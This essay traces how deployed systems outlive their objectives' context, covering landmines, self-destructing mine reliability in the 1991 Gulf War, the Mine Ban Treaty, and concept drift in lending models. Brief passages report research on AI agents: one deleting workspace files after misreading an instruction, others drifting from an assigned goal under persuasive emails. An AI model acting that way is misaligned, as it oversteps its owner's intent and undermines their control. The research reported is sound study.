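# When deployed systems outlive the context their objectives were set for

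## What it means for an objective to outlive its context

Many machines and computer programs run until something stops them, so they can keep acting on an objective after the reasons for setting it have lapsed. Landmines are the clearest example. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or disturbs it, and *Measured in decades* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) describes such mines as active long after the conflict in which they were laid. The same thing happens with the statistical models that banks and hospitals use to predict outcomes, with forgotten trading code, and with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks using tools such as e-mail or a database.

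In 2009 a mine in Angola blinded a six-year-old girl named Minga and took her left arm. The war there had ended seven years earlier, before she was born, according to UN News' *The deadly legacy of landmines*. Whoever laid the mine presumably had a military reason, but a mine responds to pressure or movement and has no way to detect a ceasefire. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against mines, grants that laying one might be justifiable for the day of a battle, or even for two months of it. But she objects in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that "the war ends; the land mine goes on killing." Casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance reached a five-year high in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

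### The terms

The rule "explode when disturbed" is a *standing objective*, a goal or rule that keeps producing action until something stops it. A system can have an objective in this sense without wanting or understanding anything. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes goals that a system must satisfy continuously from goals that it pursues until it achieves or abandons them. For example, a self-driving car must avoid collisions the whole time it is driving, but its goal of reaching the station ends when it arrives. Either kind can become a standing objective. A goal with a natural end becomes one when nothing in the system detects that the end has come.

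The *deployment context* is the set of facts about the world, the users and the orders in force that people assumed when they set the objective. People laying a minefield might assume that enemy troops will cross the ground, that farmers will not, and that headquarters wants the ground held. An objective can depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and no system can check those.

The *owner* is the person or body with both the authority and the means to change or stop the system. A system can be left with no one who has both. On 13 November 2026, a mine left behind by Syria's ousted government injured a man working on farmland (Hadawe, 2026, *Landmine explosion injures 27-year-old man while farming in Hama*). The ousted government can no longer order the mine's removal. Its successor has the authority but may not know where the mines are.

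A *stop condition* is the event or test that should end a system's activity. An ordinary mine's only built-in stop condition is its own explosion.

*Context-stale behaviour*, finally, is action that still fits the objective as set but no longer serves its purpose, because the deployment context has changed.

### Three ways to go stale

Sometimes the situation that prompted an objective has ended. In 2003, coalition forces breached the minefields around Baghdad within hours. The ICRC reports that the same mines were still killing and injuring civilians years later.

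In other cases, the inputs change meaning. Imagine a bank's model that learned during a boom to treat a recent job change as a sign of rising pay. In a recession, a job change more often means that someone lost a good job and took a worse one, but the model still scores that person as safe.

An objective can also become outdated because its owner has changed plans or left. If a manager sets an AI agent to reserve a meeting room in Leeds every month, then moves the project to York or leaves the company, the agent keeps making the reservations. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem called *intent drift*, in which instructions that a user has replaced or withdrawn still influence what an agent does.

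One system can go stale in several ways at once. When the mine in Hama went off, the battle was over and the mine no longer had an owner. Each kind of staleness needs a different remedy because the missing information has to come from a different source. A timer can roughly approximate the end of a battle, but to detect that a line on a loan application has changed its meaning, someone has to compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. When an owner changes plans, only the owner knows at first, and the system cannot act on the change until someone communicates it.

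### Distribution shift and concept drift

There are more exact terms for prediction models, where X is the input a model receives and Y is the outcome it predicts. P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is, given the input. Their product is the joint distribution of the data, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X).

*Distribution shift* means any difference in distribution between the data a model is used on and the data it learned from. *Concept drift* is the narrower case in which P(Y|X) changes over time, so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. When P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, the change is usually called *covariate shift*. These definitions follow *Drift Happens* (2026), which treats concept drift as one kind of distribution shift. Other papers use other conventions. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) nearly reverses the terms,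 using "concept drift" for the general case and "distributional shift" as a name for the narrow one.

An invented example shows the difference. A lender trained a model on the 1,000 loans it made in one year. Of these, 800 went to people with permanent jobs, 5% of whom defaulted, and 200 went to people on temporary contracts, 20% of whom defaulted. The model's only input is the type of contract, and it predicts exactly those two default rates.

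| | Permanent jobs | Temporary contracts | Defaults forecast | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 800 loans, 5% default | 200 loans, 20% default | 80 | 80 |
| Later year, covariate shift | 500 loans, 5% default | 500 loans, 20% default | 125 | 125 |
| Later year, concept drift | 800 loans, 15% default | 200 loans, 20% default | 80 | 160 |

Under covariate shift, temporary workers now make up half the borrowers. Defaults rise, but the model forecast the rise correctly. Under concept drift, the mix of borrowers is the same as in the training year, but permanent jobs have become less secure. Three times as many permanent workers default, and the model forecasts only half the defaults that occur.

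A monitor that tracked only the inputs would raise an alarm in the year the model was right and miss the year it was wrong. The overall default rate would not distinguish the two years, since it rises in both. The lender has to wait for outcomes and compare them group by group, and a loan can take years to default. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept drift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which is what a model of this type estimates.

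In real data, covariate shift also does damage when the group that has grown was rare in the training data. If the lender had made ten loans to temporary workers instead of 200, its 20% figure would have been little better than a guess. The mix of inputs and their relation to the outcome can also change together, so *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the term "pure covariate drift" for cases in which only the mix changes.

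### Malfunctions, bad goals and goal drift

A mine that kills a farmer twenty years after a ceasefire is working as designed and meets its specification. An unexploded shell in the same field, by contrast, has malfunctioned, because it should have exploded when it hit the ground. Restoring a system to its specification therefore does not correct context-stale behaviour. Better reliability can make the problem worse, since a more durable mine stays dangerous for longer.

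Some objectives were wrong from the start. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent, told only to "Protect the environment", deleted some of the files in its workspace. According to the audit, the agent probably took "environment" to mean the computing environment, and a history of file-handling tasks made it more likely to do so. Circumstances had not changed between the instruction and the deletion. One way to tell such a case from a stale objective is to ask whether the same action would have served the owner's purpose on the day the objective was set. Laying a minefield may have done so, but deleting the files would not have.

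In *goal drift*, by contrast, the goal is still valid but the agent departs from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. They then fed the agents e-mails and news articles that encouraged them to pursue profit instead, though no message ordered them to change goals. All four models drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents resist this kind of pressure better, but often drift themselves when their context includes the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted.

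Drift is not always clearly distinct from staleness. In another part of their experiment, Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal first, such as profit until the fund passed $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions. An agent had to look up the size of the fund to discover that the temporary goal had ended. All the agents drifted further from the main goal when the temporary phase had lasted longer. This is drift relative to the main goal, but relative to the temporary goal it looks much like staleness, because an objective still produces action after its stop condition has been met.

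Training an agent to hold on to its goal reduces drift, but it plausibly also makes the agent more likely to hold on to a goal that is out of date. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics (the theory of control and feedback) to AI agents, proposes separating the routine work of keeping to a goal from the decision to revise it, which may involve asking a human overseer. It argues that confusing the two leads to either excessive rigidity or uncontrolled drift.

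### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener described much of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines act so fast that human criticism of them may arrive long after it is relevant. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they really want. This advice is about choosing the goal well, and it fits his example of a machine that learns from war games and wins on points but sacrifices national survival. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Maximum output was presumably a sensible goal while the bottles sold, so more care at the outset would not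 have saved him. He could have shut the factory at any time but did not know when he needed to. Wiener made the general point in a later edition of *Cybernetics*, in reply to people who said that we can always turn machines off. To do so effectively, we need information about whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that we will have it.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program that could beat him, replied to Wiener's essay in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that the intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the large positive contribution that computers had made.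 His point about will is sound for every machine that either man knew, but it does little to answer the worry about stale objectives, because a purpose specified in advance is the kind that goes out of date.

### Four questions for each case

Wiener's factory owner had the switch and lacked the information. Other cases break down elsewhere, and four questions help to find the place.

An ordinary pressure mine needs no power supply or further orders, but software needs a running computer, a schedule or trigger, valid passwords, and usually somebody who pays the bill. Losing any of these could have stopped the system, so explaining why it kept acting involves finding out who kept supplying them and why.

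Here, a system perceives a change if it receives some signal of the change and has a rule for acting on that signal. A mine receives no signal that the war has ended. In the lender's year of concept drift, the change did not show in the inputs, although it eventually showed in the outcomes. An AI agent can often get the information but may not look for it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps writing queries for a database's old layout after someone has renamed the columns, because it does not check the current layout. Some of those queries return wrong answers without any error message.

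Knowing who could stop a system requires knowing who owns it and what its design requires the owner to do. Under *expiry*, the system stops automatically at a preset time. Under *renewal*, it stops unless the owner confirms at set intervals that it should continue. *Recall* is an outside command that ends the activity. These differ most when the owner has disappeared, because expiry and renewal still stop the system, while a system that depends on recall keeps running. *Decommissioning* goes further by permanently removing the system's function, its permissions and any remaining copies.

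A failed attempt to stop a system can leave things as they were or make them worse. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, the boy does not know the words that stop the enchanted broom from fetching water. He breaks it in two, and both halves go on fetching. A failure can also leave people believing that a system has stopped when it has not. A *dud*, a munition that failed to explode or to destroy itself as designed, may still be dangerous, and anyone who trusts that it worked as designed has less reason to keep away from it.

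## Landmines after the war has ended

A typical antipersonnel mine has a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge. In a pressure mine, a foot pushes down a plate, which releases a firing pin that strikes the detonator. In a tripwire mine, a leg pulls a wire that releases the pin. Many designs have no battery or electronics. A mine is about as simple as an autonomous system can be. It has one input and one possible action, and no human approves the action before it happens.

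Both civilians and soldiers can set off landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) defines an antipersonnel mine as a munition designed to explode from "the presence, proximity, or contact of a person", who could be a child or a soldier. An antivehicle mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle, but a bus is heavy enough. Armed groups also make improvised mines from whatever explosives they can get, and a person on foot can probably set off most of these.

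A buried mine needs no upkeep and decays slowly. Unless it is designed to destroy or disable itself after a set time, it stays armed until somebody triggers or removes it, or it decays too much to work. YubaNet (2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, as saying that mines kill and injure people "often decades after they were placed".

### Casualties in 2025

Each year the campaign publishes Landmine Monitor, a worldwide count of people killed or injured by mines and *explosive remnants of war*, the unexploded or abandoned munitions that remain after fighting. The 2026 edition, published on 24 November, records 6,929 casualties in 2025, including at least 1,955 deaths. The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG).

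Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and that children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known. The records are patchy, and more than a third of all entries for 2024 gave no age group.

Syria and Myanmar together account for half of the 2025 total. In the table, the figures up to 2024 come from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and those for 2025 from ABC News.

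| Recorded casualties | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 834 | 933 | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Myanmar | 545 | 1,003 | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| All countries | 4,709 | 5,757 | 6,279 | 6,929 |

The worldwide total rose by 650 from 2024 to 2025. Most of the increase came from Syria, where a long civil war had just ended and the total rose by 587. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use, production and acquisition of mines among the causes of the 2025 total. New use certainly matters in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, but Myanmar's total fell.

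### Why peace can raise the toll

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and displaced Syrians began to go home. The UN's humanitarian office counted 463 casualties between December and the end of February, a third of them children, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports. That is more than five a day, compared with an average of fewer than three a day over 2024. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote Landmine Monitor, told the Associated Press that Syria is "a post-war crisis" and attributed the casualty figures to people returning (ABC News). Returnees encounter mines and unexploded munitions in residential neighbourhoods, on farmland, on roads and in public buildings, according to Hadawe's news article *Landmine Monitor 2026* (2026).

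The number of casualties depends on how many live mines are in the ground and how often people go near them. War tends to keep civilians away from the most heavily mined places, because these are front lines and the residents have fled.

Mine casualties can rise after a war even as deminers clear the mines, because people return to the mined land. A hypothetical village is empty during a war, and its mines hurt no one. In the first year after the war, 500 families return. Each makes 200 trips a year to its fields, and each trip carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of setting off a mine. That makes 100,000 trips and about five casualties. By the second year, deminers have removed half the mines, which halves the risk of each trip, but 2,000 families now live in the village. They make 400,000 trips and suffer about ten casualties, twice as many as in the first year, though nobody has laid new mines.

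Exposure may not explain all of the rise in Syria's casualties. They were already increasing slowly before the government fell, and the end of the fighting may have made it easier to record accidents that would previously have gone unreported. But the timing closely fits the return of civilians, so deminers save more lives by first clearing the places people return to than by starting with the densest minefields. Syria's defence ministry says it gives priority to homes, farmland, roads and communities to which residents are returning. By the ministry's count, which Hadawe cites, its engineers had neutralised more than 315,000 mines and other munitions by November 2026.

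### What the totals mix together

Not all of these casualties come from mines that have outlived a war. To begin with, many do not come from mines at all. The device breakdown for 2024 in the 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor looks like this:

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made antipersonnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Antivehicle mines | 157 | 3% |
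| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% |
| Explosive remnants of war, including cluster munitions | 1,489 | 24% |
| Unknown | 255 | 4% |

Explosive remnants are munitions that malfunctioned or were left behind, not mines working as designed. They typically do harm when somebody handles them, often a child who mistakes one for a toy. Remnants caused more than half of all child casualties in 2024.

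The totals also don't show when the mines were laid, so they can't tell us how many people old mines hurt each year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that Myanmar's armed forces have laid antipersonnel mines every year since the campaign's first report in 1999, and almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. A mine that kills a villager there a week after soldiers buried it does grave harm, but it is not context-stale, because the war is still on and the soldiers may still want the mine where it is. Recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024, and the campaign attributes the overall rise in casualties since 2022 mainly to recent contamination in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

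Finally, casualty records are incomplete, and badly so in wartime. In June 2026 the Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed just over 700 casualties in Myanmar, but five months later the figure was 1,891. For Ukraine in 2024, the campaign counted 293 casualties and the UN human rights office counted 283. The campaign's researchers take the close match as a sign that both counts miss many of the same cases.

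### Where casualties have fallen

Landmine casualties have fallen in some post-war countries. Cambodia suffered thousands a year in the mid-1990s, but in 2024 it was not among the 11 countries with more than 100. Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose war ended in 1995, still has mined land but does not appear on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' list of countries with recorded casualties in 2024. Time alone does not reduce casualties. Afghanistan recorded 624 that year, three years after the Taliban took power and the main fighting ended, and UN News (2025) reports that 77% of the country's casualties were children.

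It is hard to say how much of the improvement in Cambodia or Bosnia came from clearance, how much from teaching people about the danger (*risk education*) and how much from the way people resettled. In the invented village, clearance makes each trip less risky, while risk education leads people to make fewer dangerous trips and to leave suspicious objects alone. Resettlement raises the number of trips at first, but families who stay for years learn which fields to avoid. All three happened over the same decades in the same places, so their effects cannot be separated using the decline in casualties alone.

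Risk education is cheap and can start at once, so it is useful until the land is cleared. In Syria, bakeries that serve displaced people have printed warnings on bread packaging. Croatia built a phone app that sounds an alert when the user nears a hazardous area, and authorities in Iraq's Kurdistan region have sent text messages in farming seasons and after rains that may unearth explosives. A mine cannot use the information in a warning, so the possible victim has to act on it, and not everyone can. The campaign notes that people often enter areas they know are dangerous because they have no other land to farm. It describes men and boys as the most exposed, largely because of how they earn a living.

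### Finding and removing the mines

Removing a minefield begins with finding it. In a *non-technical survey*, a team gathers military records, accident reports and residents' accounts, and rules out areas where it finds no evidence of mines. In a *technical survey*, deminers enter the suspected area with detectors or other tools to find the edges of the minefield. They mark the dangerous part with signs or fences. Clearance comes last and takes longest, because deminers must search the whole area and destroy what they find.

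A few mines, or just the suspicion of them, can keep people off a great deal of land. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,115 square kilometres for use in 2024, about 80% of it through non-technical survey. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes the whole area as cleared, which greatly overstates how much ground deminers searched. Somalia released 67 square kilometres that year, 63 of them through surveys alone. Deminers there cleared 0.68 square kilometres, in which they found four antipersonnel mines.

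In 2025, deminers worldwide cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed about 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's summary of the annual study *Clearing the Mines* (*2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2026). Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the area. On average, deminers searched about 1,400 square metres, a fifth of a football pitch, for every mine they destroyed, so most of their work is confirming that land contains no mines. Teknisk Ukeblad reports a larger cleared area from Landmine Monitor 2026, 388 square kilometres in 22 countries, presumably because the two studies count different land as cleared. Both found a decline from 2024, by 18% in Landmine Monitor and by over 7% in *Clearing the Mines*.

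Searching for mines is slow even when it is funded. Tajikistan's remaining minefields are dense and often remote, and extreme weather is shortening the season when deminers can work. Maps are also incomplete. In 2024, seven treaty members reported more contamination than the year before because they had found mined land they hadn't known about. Croatian authorities have declared the country free of known mines, but the work took nearly 30 years.

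### Who pays

Governments and other donors spent about $1.1 billion on mine action in 2025, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. Dividing that by the number of antipersonnel mines destroyed gives roughly $9,500 a mine. This is only a rough guide to how expensive it is to clear a mine that a soldier may have laid in minutes, because the money also pays for surveys, the removal of other explosives, risk education and help for survivors.

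Most of the money for mine action comes from abroad. In 2024 foreign donors gave $761 million, and 26 affected countries put $306 million into their own programmes. The five largest donors supplied 62% of the foreign money, so a policy change by one donor can close a programme in another country. The United States remained the largest donor in 2024 but gave over a third less than in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that cuts by the United States and others ended several mine action programmes.

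Where the money goes also matters. Ukraine received a third of all foreign funding in 2024, and MAG warns that donors are concentrating on a handful of countries at war while other heavily mined countries get much less. Money therefore often goes to new minefields instead of old ones. Niger has only 0.18 square kilometres left to clear, but it released none of that land in 2024, citing a lack of money, equipment and trained people as well as the threat from armed groups' explosives. Its fifth extension gives it until the end of 2029 to finish.

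### The Mine Ban Treaty

Countries adopted the treaty in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Its main aim is to keep mines out of the ground. Members must immediately stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land under their jurisdiction or control. They must also warn people who live near mines, and members that are able to help survivors must do so. The ban does not cover antivehicle mines.

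The treaty makes each member state responsible for clearing abandoned minefields on territory it now controls, whoever laid the mines. A new government therefore cannot disclaim mines left by its predecessor or an invader, though it may lack the maps and money to clear them. Syria has not joined the treaty, and its new government is clearing mines without a treaty deadline.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have done much better at destroying stocks than at clearing land. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. At the pace of 2025, deminers would need over 470 years to remove that many from the ground. Armies would never have laid all of them, but clearing even a small fraction would have taken decades. The exceptions are Greece and Ukraine, which still hold stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010.

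Members have often extended their clearance deadlines, as the treaty allows. Of the 32 members that still had a deadline in 2025, 26 had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. Zimbabwe asked for its sixth extension in March 2025, two years after saying that it would finish on time. Even so, MAG reports that treaty members accounted for 95% of the land cleared worldwide in 2025. This suggests that the treaty helps, although countries that want to clear their mines are also more likely to join, and the treaty does not require non-members to report their clearance.

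### The withdrawals

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, the first members to do so. Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. The treaty now has 162 members.

The five governments point to growing military threats from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. They argue that a small country facing a larger army needs every means of slowing an invasion, and that a ban binding only one side puts the defender at a disadvantage. In effect, they argue that the treaty has outlived its context, because they accepted it when an attack seemed less likely. Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland has announced plans to make a million from 2028, Norwegian People's Aid told Teknisk Ukeblad. Poland's order alone would be about 130 times the number of antipersonnel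 mines that deminers destroyed worldwide in 2025.

Ukraine instead notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation for the duration of the war. The Star reports that military analysts think leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. But the treaty has no provision for suspension, and under Article 20 a member that is at war when its withdrawal notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would most want to escape the ban during a war. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls the suspension unlawful and reports increasing signs that Ukraine is using antipersonnel mines, though the scale is unclear.

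Campaigners reject the military argument as well as the legal one. Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, told Teknisk Ukeblad that antipersonnel mines have very limited value in modern warfare, harm almost only civilians and keep killing long after a war ends. ICBL-CMC (2025), the joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, says that "turning back is not an option". Campaigners see the ban as meant to hold under any circumstances, so they don't think worsening security justifies dropping it.

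The evidence that mines cause harm after a war is stronger than the evidence of their military value. Casualty figures cannot establish what mines would do on the Polish or Finnish border. Armies have reasons to conceal their losses, so the recorded civilian share of casualties is probably somewhat too high. A minefield may also serve its purpose without hurting anyone, by making an attacker take another route.

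A country that mines its own territory has an advantage over Syria's new government because it can map each minefield as it lays it and has good reason to want the land back. This helps only if the country still holds the land and the maps when the war ends, and can afford to clear the mines. Ukraine released 28 square kilometres of mined land in 2024. It planned to release 205 in 2025, and it expects the fighting to add more mined land.

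## Mines built to destroy themselves

A country can lose its minefield maps, its money or the mined land before a war ends. A mine that stops working by itself at a preset time depends on none of these. Governments first wrote this kind of expiry into the law of war in 1907, for sea mines.

### From drifting sea mines to Amended Protocol II

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that exploded when a ship touched them. Some broke loose, drifted, and went on sinking Chinese fishing boats and merchant ships after the war. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 allowed navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the navy's control, and anchored ones only if they became harmless as soon as they broke loose.

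An unanchored mine therefore needed a timer. An anchored mine could use a more exact stop condition, because a mechanism can detect when the cable stops pulling. For mines that stayed on their moorings, the convention relied on people, requiring each power to do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ended. States whose existing mines fell short of the standard only had to convert them as soon as possible.

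A comparable rule for land came much later, in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, it restricts antipersonnel mines without banning them. Its strictest rules cover mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of these mines, once activated, may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. Together, the two features must leave no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines able to function after 120 days.

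Suppose an army scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them arm. The protocol allows up to 100 to remain after 30 days, but only one to still work as a mine by day 120. If 100 remain, the backup has to disable 99 of them. The protocol allows those 99 to stay where they are, though they still contain explosive.

An army that lays antipersonnel mines by hand must either meet the same standard or guard the minefield. If it chooses to guard, it must mark the edges, fence the area, post soldiers to watch it, and clear the mines before leaving or hand the duty to another state's forces. The army is excused from these duties if enemy action forces it out, and whoever takes the ground must then maintain the protections as far as feasible. Unlike a self-destruct timer, which keeps running after everyone has left, fencing and guarding work only while an army is present and willing to do them.

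The protocol sets no percentages for scattered antivehicle mines. Article 6(3) requires a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". They should be designed to stop the mine from working when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". This comes close to a legal ban on mines that keep working after the reason for laying them has gone. But a commander who wants a road blocked has to guess in advance how long the need will last. The mines will outlast their purpose if the guess is too long, and the road will reopen while the enemy can still use it if the guess is too short.

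Amended Protocol II requires record-keeping and clearance even for mines built to destroy themselves. Armies must record the location, number and type of the mines they scatter, when they scattered them, and how long the timers run. When the fighting stops, each side must clear without delay the mines in areas it controls. It must also give its records of mines outside those areas to the other side and to the UN Secretary-General, though it may withhold them while either side's troops are still on the other's territory.

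### How a mine expires

All US self-destructing mines since 1970 have used the same basic design, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of the 1991 Gulf War. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, investigates for the US Congress.

A scattered mine needs two signals at launch before it will arm: a physical one, such as the spin of an artillery shell, and an electronic one, which also starts the self-destruct timer. The timer usually runs for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A short countdown gives the mine time to come to rest and the launching aircraft or vehicle time to get away. The mine then tests its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once. The others become active and stay active until something triggers them or the timer runs out.

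Mines start to destroy themselves at 80% of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and a 15-day mine at any time from day 12. To be safe, bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching leftover air-dropped Gator mines, about one and a half times the longest timer setting.

If self-destruction fails, the battery should still run down within 120 days, and the mine cannot fire without it. A broken circuit can prevent self-destruction, but the battery goes flat without any other part having to work. Unlike self-destruction, though, a flat battery leaves the explosive on the ground, in a casing that looks the same as before.

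### Twelve expected, 1,977 found

In 1991, US forces scattered 117,634 self-destructing mines in Kuwait and Iraq. Of these, 116,770 were Gators, which come in cluster bombs containing both antitank and antipersonnel mines. Marine artillery fired the rest, 432 RAAM antitank mines and 432 ADAM antipersonnel mines. The Defense Department told GAO that self-destruction works 99.99% of the time. At that rate, about 12 of the mines should have failed to self-destruct.

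Kuwait divided its battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. In one sector, the American company Conventional Munitions Systems reported finding 1,977 duds of these mine types, about 1.7% of all the mines US forces used in the war.

The department later gave an even lower failure rate. In *Landmine Policy*, a 2020 Pentagon statement, Mercado puts the chance that a US mine is still active after its preset period at 6 in 1 million. The table applies each standard or claim to the 117,634 mines of 1991, although the protocol's limits came later and cover only antipersonnel mines.

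| Source of the figure | What it measures | Mines out of 117,634 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, 30-day limit | 10% have not self-destructed | 11,763 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% fail to self-destruct as intended | 2,353 to 5,882 |
| CMS | Duds found in one sector of seven | 1,977 |
| Amended Protocol II, 120-day limit | 1 in 1,000 still function | 118 |
| Defense Department, 2002 | 0.01% fail to self-destruct | 12 |
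| Defense Department, 2020 | 6 in 1 million still active | 0.7 |

The Army manual that GAO quotes gives a failure rate at least 200 times the one the department gave GAO. The CMS count is consistent with the manual's rate.

In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense rejected the count, objecting that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. In its best example, CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but US forces had fired only 432 of these mines. Nobody has explained the discrepancy, and it is a good reason to distrust the RAAM figure.

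Without RAAM, there are still 1,231 duds among 117,202 mines, or about 1%. The ADAM figure looks doubtful too, since 185 duds would be 43% of all the ADAM mines fired. Excluding both types leaves 1,046 duds among 116,770 Gators, or 0.9%. Antipersonnel mines made up less than a quarter of the Gators dropped but 80% of the Gator duds found.

US forces may also have used more mines than they recorded. An Army review found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that American units later discovered they were moving through Gator minefields. Counting the extra mines would lower the dud rate, but not to 0.01%. At that rate, 1,046 duds would require more than 10 million Gators, and the United States owned fewer than 700,000.

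The true share of mines left on the ground was probably higher than 0.9%, because CMS searched only one sector and the mines fell across two countries. But multiplying that figure by seven would be a mistake, because the CMS sector included Al Jaber airbase, which US aircraft had mined heavily to keep Iraqi forces from using it.

The department also complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded munitions. This is partly fair to say of GAO's discussion of casualties. Service records attributed no US casualties to American mines, and GAO could add only that such mines might have caused some of the 142 casualties from unidentified explosions. But the complaint does not affect the figure of 1,977, because CMS listed about 118,000 other duds separately. GAO also noted that the department had offered no alternative figures and had used the CMS data in its own study of clean-up costs.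 The department's manager for mine programmes had visited the site and thought the company's records thorough and accurate, but GAO itself did not examine the evidence behind them.

### A dud is not always a live mine

The 0.01% appears to describe mines that armed and then failed to destroy themselves, but CMS counted every mine it found, including any that had never armed. The department's letter did not raise this weakness in the comparison between 12 and 1,977.

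Some mines never arm. In Gator tests, 99% of mines survived the landing, but 3% of the surviving antitank mines and 5% of the surviving antipersonnel mines did not arm. If the same rates applied in 1991, about 4,000 Gators never armed. That is almost four times as many Gators as CMS found, so unarmed mines alone could account for all of the ones it found. In a test of Volcano, a system that scatters mines from a vehicle or helicopter, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 were harmless because they had not armed, and only one was a dud that could have exploded. One in 564 is well above 0.01%, but one case is not enough to establish a rate.

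The leftover mines were not necessarily safe. Former CMS staff told GAO that more than a year after the war, they saw what they believed were Gator mines explode with nothing apparently setting them off. They suspected the desert heat. The batteries should have been dead for months by then. In one of the Gator tests, an antitank mine that had not exploded when triggered activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

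The Kuwaiti count is therefore good evidence that many mines stay on the ground after their timers have run out, but it gives little indication of how many could still work as mines.

The department's low failure rates come from proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, none of which were found live afterwards. For those conditions, that result rules out a failure rate much above 1 in 22,000, with 95% confidence. The tests were too few to establish a rate as low as 6 in 1 million, and Mercado does not explain where that figure came from.

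Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines are less reliable on battlefields with sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation or hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, Marines found that shifting sand covered surface mines and exposed buried ones. Even away from the battlefield, RAAM mines had a dud rate of over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones, according to a 2000 Army study, although it did not separate live mines from dead ones.

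### The argument over US policy

The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its policy has changed with its presidents. Barack Obama limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014. In January 2020, Donald Trump's administration lifted that limit for mines that expire, which it called "non-persistent". Joe Biden restored the limit, according to the Stimson Center, but in November 2024 his administration agreed to send non-persistent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

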